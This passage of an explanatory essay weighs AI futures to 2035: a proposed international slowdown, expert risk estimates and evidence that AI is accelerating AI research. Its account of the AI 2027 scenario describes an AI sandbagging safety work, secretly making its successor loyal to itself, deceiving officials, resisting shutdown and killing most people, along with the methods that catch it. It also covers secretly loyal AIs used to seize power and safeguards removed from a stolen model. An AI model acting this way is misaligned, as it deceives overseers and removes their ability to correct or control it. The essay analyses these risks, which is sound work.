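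The plan has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers monitoring chips and deterring cheats in great detail but has almost no procedures for making decisions. For example, it is unclear who decides if China thinks a model is safe enough to release and America doesn't. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, suggests that regulators who can see each other's rules and research could negotiate until the rules match. That might work for technical questions but would help less when the two governments want different things, although the limit on AI would presumably stay where it was until they agreed.

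The openness that makes such negotiation possible would also help secret projects. The same co-author estimates that if companies published all their methods, a secret project could use about 38% of the progress they made, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. But outsiders would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of none. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues in its subtitle that openness would let people learn what is scary and stop doing it.

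The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they only cap computing power for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. These are one person's guesses, and the 95% assumes that the deal lasts. Another co-author gives any international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a breakdown left the world no better off than no slowdown at all, the chance of a great future under Plan A would be a little under 60%. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

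A breakdown could also leave the world worse off, which is probably the best argument against the plan. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and Kokotajlo says companies that resumed racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. If research sped up in proportion, which is an exaggeration, ten times the chips would cut a two-year step to about ten weeks. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the same point about cheating, arguing that the longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret project would need to overtake the frozen frontier, and the less time each country would have to respond.

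Under the authors' plan, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them from the other. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its machines as it left, and both would be back to roughly the stock of chips they had at the start. The group calculates that a country that cheated by hiding 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. The co-author still puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%.

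Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks Plan A moves too fast. He calls it the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He would rather shut down AI development. The authors reply that a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for, and Kokotajlo adds that Plan A lets governments extend the pause until alignment is solved.

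### How much delay is worth

Plan A and Amodei's essay promise similar things for 2035. Alexander wants cures for cancer by then too, and says the choice is between those and an uncontrolled superintelligence in 2033. Plan A and Amodei's essay conflict most clearly over China. Amodei wants democracies to get ahead and bargain from strength, while the AI Futures Project wants the leader to accept a tie. A government can't fully pursue both. America's lead is one reason China might agree to a tie, since a tie is better than losing, but it also makes a tie less attractive to America.

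They also differ on how much more a superintelligence could do than a very large number of human-level experts. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks slow experiments and missing data would soon limit what the extra intelligence achieved in other sciences. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more skeptical. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. Mowshowitz answers that superintelligence is probably coming soon, but that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and say so.

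A rough calculation shows why people on either side of that divide reach opposite conclusions. About 60 million people die each year. If Plan A delayed expert-level AI by five years, and that AI could have prevented every death, 300 million people would die because of the delay, or just under 4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about four percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because AI couldn't prevent every death and the plan allows a lot of medical progress before 2035. Counting future generations would lower it much further. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions, so for him the delay is easily justified. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, no delay can lower it by four points, and they would see the same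 five years mainly as a delay to medicine.

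## What a bad 2035 would look like

Human extinction is the worst outcome researchers fear from AI, but most of the bad futures they describe would leave nearly everyone alive. People could lose control of AI systems, or a handful of people could use obedient ones to seize power. Terrorists could use AI to build a weapon. Workers and voters could slowly lose their influence without anybody intending it. Or the AI industry could collapse before it delivered much of what it promised. These failures need different remedies. Making an AI always obey its owner would prevent it from turning on people by itself, but would also help an owner who wanted to stage a coup.

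### Losing control in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how people could lose control of AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

The trouble starts in training, where OpenBrain mostly rewards its models for succeeding at hard tasks and puts little emphasis on honesty. When answers can't be checked, training rewards those that look honest, whether or not they are. By September 2027 this has produced Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning that its aims are not the ones its developers intended. It is driven to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats its rules much as a profit-hungry chief executive treats regulations. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Every week they make a year's worth of progress on the company's algorithms, and they reason in strings of numbers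 that people can't read.

Agent-4 is supposed to help design its successor, but it secretly plans to make the successor loyal to itself. An older model, Agent-3, finds the first clue when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they get better at some safety research. This suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that scan its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover that its tasks give it no reason to have, though none of this is proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

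The story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors branches here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but don't change Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve it, and Agent-5 wins the trust of most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing, and both countries let AI run huge robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with one new AI, which secretly serves their aims. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, and it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In 2035 the Earth is a landscape of data centres and laboratories.

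In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, then questions isolated copies about their past research. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It then builds a weaker model that reasons in English. This model is misaligned too, but researchers can read its reasoning, see how each training method has gone wrong, and keep trying until one works. OpenBrain loses its lead over China in the process, but the president gives it most of its American rivals' computing power, and early in 2028 it slowly pulls ahead again. A superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and stays loyal. By about 2030 poverty has ended and people are settling the solar system.

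Until 2030, the two endings would look much the same to most people. In both, AI cures diseases, the economy booms, people who lose their jobs receive generous incomes, and America and China make peace through a treaty their AIs negotiated. Prosperity in 2028 would therefore not be evidence that people were still in control. The outcome depends on whether researchers can read an AI's reasoning while they can still switch it off. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

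The hopeful ending needs a lot of luck, and the AI Futures Project admits that it makes optimistic technical assumptions. In an early 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the group considers it plausible that Agent-4 would resist being shut down. The group also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which would make any pause harder to agree on.

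The disaster isn't inevitable either. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say researchers don't agree on what goals early AGIs would have, and an AI without Agent-4's mixture of drives might never plot. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but its members' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the story, the takeover comes less than three years after Agent-4's plotting is discovered, so the discovery could come as late as 2032 and the takeover could still happen by 2035.

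### A few people with obedient AI

Even in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, 10 to 20 executives and officials control superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't say whether this group eventually gives up its power, because they find both outcomes plausible.

A dictator has always needed soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could do all their jobs and never refuse. An executive at an AI company might secretly train its AIs to be loyal to him, then have them build the same loyalty into every later generation. Once armies and ministries depended on those AIs, he would control those institutions too. A president could gain similar control more openly by insisting that military AIs obey the commander-in-chief. Elections might continue, with one side getting superhuman advice on strategy and its opponents getting subtly bad advice from AIs they believed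 were loyal to them.

Companies could make this much harder by training AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the aims of future models. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, which makes it difficult to plot with its help. But the people who would have to adopt these safeguards would also gain the most from leaving them out.

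Restricting AI to tools that can't act on their own would not remove this danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes one future in which such tools help keep a totalitarian state in power permanently. If a government could use them to read every message and recognise every face, it would have little need for AI that acts on its own.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the LEAP panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are now, and the median expert expected little change. But experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, will have become authoritarian by then. Of the 59 AI safety specialists surveyed in February 2026,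 43 wanted their field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI.

### Weapons in more hands

An attacker with AI might not need a government's resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes terrorists, or even individuals, using automated research to develop a devastating weapon quickly and in secret.

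In the *AI 2027* scenario, outside testers examine a cheaper model before OpenBrain releases it to the public. After they train it further on published data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making one. The company's safeguards block such requests as long as the model runs on its own servers, but someone who stole the model could remove them. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the weapon without getting caught. AI would help most with knowledge and troubleshooting, so the danger depends partly on how far a lack of expertise, rather than of equipment or nerve, stops attackers now.

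Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies take no extra precautions.

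The study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still a reason to doubt that the experts had mass death in mind each time.

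LEAP asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying gives a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. Fewer expected somebody to use AI deliberately as a weapon.

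### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose much of their power without an attack or a plot, through decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow or go out of business. Workers who are no longer needed can't threaten to strike. As wages shrink, governments collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies, so they have less reason to care what most citizens want.

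The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* reaches this point in about 2029. Everybody has enough to live on, but even the richest tycoons can't compare to the few people who control the AIs. *AI 2027* likens governments in this scenario to a poor country with giant oil fields, because nearly all their revenue will come from AI. Citizens of such a country live well only as long as the government chooses to share the money.

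Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) considers subtler losses. The university asked about 300 technology experts how AI would change 12 human traits by 2035. For nine traits, including empathy, deep thinking and a sense of purpose, more experts expected harm than benefit. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The university chose whom to invite, so the results can't be generalized to all experts.

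LEAP's panellists gave similarly mixed answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. Among the experts, 73% thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 58% thought the same about making difficult decisions. But 68% expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. One reason might be that AI is becoming a substitute for company. An earlier LEAP forecast was that 15% of adults will use AI for companionship by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

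Optimists and pessimists could both be right about how AI will affect people's thinking. Someone with an AI adviser may make better decisions than she does today, but much worse ones whenever the adviser is unavailable. How much that matters depends on whether the adviser can be trusted, which is the central question in *AI 2027*.

### A crash before the benefits arrive

AI could also disappoint. In the "Slow Burn" scenario from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, progress slows, few organisations adopt AI and the economy gains little. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* includes a future in which AI plateaus and funding dries up.

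A crash would probably start because companies pay for data centres before customers pay for what the data centres produce. If models stopped improving, or firms found them too unreliable to be worth the price, revenue would fall short of what companies had promised investors. Companies that had borrowed heavily would struggle to repay, and their lenders would lose money. Spending on new models would collapse, and so would much of the research that was supposed to cure diseases.

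This would be the mildest of the five failures, since economies recover from crashes. After the dot-com bust of 2000, the next generation of internet services ran on fibre-optic cables laid by firms that had gone bankrupt. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, so an AI crash would leave less to build on.

Unlike the other failures, a crash is more likely if progress is slow. Axios reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project expects a slowdown to reduce the dangers of losing control of AI, concentrated power and mass unemployment. But a slowdown could make a financial crash worse, because investors have already paid for rapid progress.

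### How likely experts think disaster is

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, just over two-thirds of researchers thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among all respondents, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

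The safety specialists were much more worried, with a median estimate of a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and said that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Like their dates, these estimates may be skewed by who attended the meeting, since people who think the risk is tiny were unlikely to be there.

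The Forecasting Research Institute's study of major risks shows how the danger changes with the speed of progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI will cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years, which would mean over 800 million deaths. They answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

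| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 0.3% by 2035 with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

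### From a timeline to an overall risk

To get one overall figure, a forecaster multiplies the risk in each world by the chance of ending up in that world, then adds the results:

Overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

LEAP also has a moderate scenario between slow and rapid, but the published highlights give no risk for it. A forecaster might assume 5% by 2100, which lies between the risks for the other two. For the chance of each world, she could use the earlier LEAP results that Wladawsky-Berger describes. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario and 28% to say it most resembles the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These are predicted shares of a vote, which are not quite the same as the chance of each world, but they will do for an illustration.

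| World | Chance | Risk by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 49% | 5% (assumed) | 2.5% |
| Rapid | 23% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.3% |

The overall risk depends on how dangerous moderate progress is assumed to be. It would be 3.8% if moderate progress were only as dangerous as slow progress, and 7.8% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress.

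Now suppose new evidence of automated AI research leads her to give rapid progress a 60% chance, moderate 30% and slow 10%. Despite this large revision of her timeline, her estimate of the overall risk rises only from 5.3% to 7.7%. No revision of her timeline could take it below 2% or above 10%.

So timelines explain only part of the disagreement about danger. Even if the safety specialists were all certain of rapid progress, these conditional risks couldn't produce their 25% figure. Part of the difference is that their question included a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. They probably also think that advanced AI is more dangerous once it exists. Their answers support this, since those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher risks. The correlation between expected arrival date and estimated risk was −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation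 in their risk estimates.

### What worries most researchers

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted the answers by hand. The most common worry was deliberate malicious use (11%), followed by misuse more generally (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). Existential risk came to 3% and was not in the top ten.

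Karanam calls this a "clear corrective" to media coverage of extinction. It is good evidence that most researchers spend little time worrying about extinction. But the question was about their greatest worry, not the probability of extinction. Somebody who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is certain to spread lies across the internet could reasonably answer "misinformation". The results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers to estimate the probability of extinction.

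The categories also separate some closely related fears. Another 4% of respondents worried about keeping AI under control, nearly 4% about the concentration of power and 1% about disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up about 12%, or slightly less if some people mentioned more than one. That is a little more than malicious use, but still a small minority. Karanam also found that the share citing existential risk, 3%, was about the same in universities and in industry, so this fear is not confined to the companies building the most advanced models.

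### Can anyone estimate these risks?

One objection to all of the catastrophe percentages is that no one has ever tested the method behind them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about a year, so they got results often enough to learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting the end of civilisation. If humanity is fine in 2100, that won't show whether 2% or 10% was the better estimate.

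The AI Impacts survey gives a reason to doubt researchers' estimates of extinction risk. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of the same outcome as a result of people failing to control AI. These can't both be right, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

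More thought doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve it among 22 people. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After 25 to 100 hours of work per person, neither side had changed its estimate much. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 170, whereas LEAP's figures differ by a factor of five between slow and rapid progress.

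None of this makes the risk zero, but nobody can reliably tell a 10% risk from a 2% risk, and a plan that makes sense only at 10% depends on that difference. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to trust because cyberattacks and infrastructure failures happen often enough for forecasters to have some experience of them. By 2035, anyone will also be able to check whether AI has killed 50 people or done $100 billion in damage.

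## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

People who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late disagree most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This is also the main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no people involved (METR, 2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three events that people often confuse. First, AI might become able to do all AI research as well and as cheaply as people. Second, progress might keep speeding up without any extra staff or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. Third, there might be an intelligence explosion,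 which the paper defines much more strictly than most people do, as AI's abilities becoming infinite in a finite time. The paper shows that an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

### A race between two exponents

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

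growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is the quality of AI software, which researchers can measure by how little computing power they need to train a model to a given level of ability. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double the growth rate, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect has been strong enough that firms have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady.

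AI research could be different, because better software can itself supply the effort. Suppose AI does all the research and R grows in proportion to S, so that software twice as good provides twice the effort. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research. A small difference between the exponents matters a lot after several doublings:

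| Doublings of S | Growth rate if λ − β = +0.2 | Growth rate if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 13% slower |
| 5 | Twice as fast | Half as fast |
| 10 | Four times as fast | A quarter as fast |

With a difference of +0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. In practice, something would stop this, such as a limit on how efficient software can be.

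With a value of −0.2, the switch to AI researchers could still cause a burst of progress. Suppose λ is 0.5 and AI multiplies research effort by ten on the day it takes over. The growth rate would roughly triple at once, then fall by 13% with each doubling. Software would become about 300 times better before progress dropped back to its old pace. If the old pace was a tripling every year, about five years of progress would happen in three. This is much less dramatic than a software-only singularity, which might produce ten years of progress in six months.

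Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress speeds itself up. They multiply three estimates, and a product above 1 means that it does. They don't assume that effort grows in proportion to software quality. Two of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale.

| Quantity | Rough value |
|---|---|
| λ divided by β, estimated by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort | 1, because both have roughly tripled each year |
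| Points gained on the index when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient | 6.5 |
| Increase in research productivity for each point gained | 9% |

The product is about 0.6, so on these figures progress does not yet speed itself up. For that to happen, each point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive, rather than 9%. But the 9% is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say AI has helped them since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

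The nine economists also cite an estimate that software becomes ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. But research effort may recently have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in METR's note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

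### Waiting for experiments

Any part of research that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can go. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the whole process goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3 times faster. If AI did that 90% a hundred times faster, the whole process would still go only 9.2 times faster.

Experiments may be the slow part of AI research. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train models with it, and the chips take just as long whether a person or an AI had the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

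The dispute is over how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. For illustration, suppose that thinking and chips start out equally important, and that AI then provides 100 times as much thinking while the number of chips stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster research goes |
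|---|---|
| 2 (thinking replaces experiments easily) | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 (thinking is little use without experiments) | 2 times |

In the last row, even an unlimited amount of thinking could do no more than double the speed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity, or how easily researchers and chips can replace each other, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They replace each other easily in the simpler of its two economic models, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for the need to run bigger experiments as the best AI models get bigger. The data cover only four companies over ten years, so the question is still open.

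Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could help answer this question by randomly varying how much staff and computing power their research teams get. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

Like a shortage of chips, parts of training that AI can't improve could turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's use to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and AI could reduce it no further.

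### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

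METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

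METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

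Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that scores jumped when these models first appeared, and that their scores have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models probably don't explain most of what METR found, because companies had already released several during METR's comparison period.

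Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the results for unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic's Mythos was a one-off leap and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. Adding recent results for unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. He concedes that someone who looks only at released models could argue for the one-off leap.

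Anthropic had reached a similar estimate. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both estimates depend on Anthropic's data, so they support each other less than they seem to.

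If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If software alone accounts for the doubling, software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.
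2. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra's estimate is about 10 times.

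Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra defines a tenfold speed-up as each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten researchers instead of one, because ten people get in each other's way. Her second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and experiments. If thinking replaces experiments less easily than that, even a tenfold speed-up would not double the pace of progress.

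METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from different evidence and reached a lower minimum. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but in every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could do. The result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

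This evidence doesn't settle whether the acceleration will feed on itself. After one year, a one-off boost from better tools looks much the same as the start of a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains this by analogy with epidemics. An epidemic's growth depends on whether each patient infects more than one other person, which can't be determined from the number of cases today. Similarly, AI progress could be fast without being self-amplifying, or could become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Cotra's subtitle, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

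Other companies may not have sped up as much as Anthropic. METR's estimate was lower when it included every developer, and Naam found that AI's time horizon on research work inside OpenAI grew slowly between June and October.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had recently left one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

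Most of them took the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, and only two clearly dismissed it. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 doubted at some point in the interview that growth would become explosive. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard.

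Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more likely to see obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field. One reason was that even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so, which makes it hard to collect examples to train on.

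*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations that interviewees gave for this split. People who believe in the technology tend to leave universities for the companies. People at the companies see new models before anyone else and have repeatedly watched progress beat expectations. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One interviewee said that bringing up an intelligence explosion at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

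METR's findings suggest that the company researchers learned something from being close to the work, at least about how quickly AI would become useful in research. One interviewee had suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and Cotra thinks Anthropic is roughly there now. The findings provide little evidence about the academics' main doubt, which concerned new ideas. The counts are approximate. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and his colleagues invited agreed to take part, Field identified the themes on his own, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions into categories.

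### Why 2036 might still look ordinary

In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman pointed to models' weaknesses, such as poor judgement, while the other two gave different reasons.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described something like Moravec's paradox, in which people keep assuming that AI will be amazing once it can win at chess or solve hard mathematics, but less changes than they expected when it does. AI might become extremely good at everything that people can turn into a test or a training exercise, yet still fall short in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility in their model, where AI research could speed itself up by making AI better at AI research while the abilities that the rest of the economy needs improve much more slowly.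 Millidge thinks this outcome is unlikely because models already apply some of what they learn in training to other tasks.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, worried that current methods might be too far from the best possible ones. He compared AI with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers kept going only by inventing something new whenever an old method reached its limit. Similarly, when the gains from training AI on more text began to shrink, reinforcement learning took over. If the next step requires an idea that today's kind of AI can't find, running a million copies of that AI won't help.

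Patel replied that it would be strange if the progress made since 2012 continued and AI still couldn't outdo people at research. He used chess to explain why AI has had a limited effect on the economy so far. Chess programs have improved steadily since the 1980s, but they went fairly quickly from always losing to the best humans to never losing to them. AI systems that do research could likewise seem unimpressive until shortly before they overtake people.

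O'Neill answered that AI may soon be excellent at research with a clear target, such as reducing a model's errors in predicting text, but that choosing the target is a different kind of research. Somebody first had to decide that predicting text was worth doing, at a time when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Schulman recalls that in OpenAI's early days, people there suspected that predicting the next word would never produce intelligence, because the important parts of a text make up so little of it. If the people who later built ChatGPT could misjudge that target, training an AI to choose the next one will be hard.

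This is a good argument against the idea that AI could improve itself without people, but a weaker one against rapid progress. People could still supply the occasional new direction while AI did everything else. Progress would then come in bursts, depending on how often someone had the right idea.

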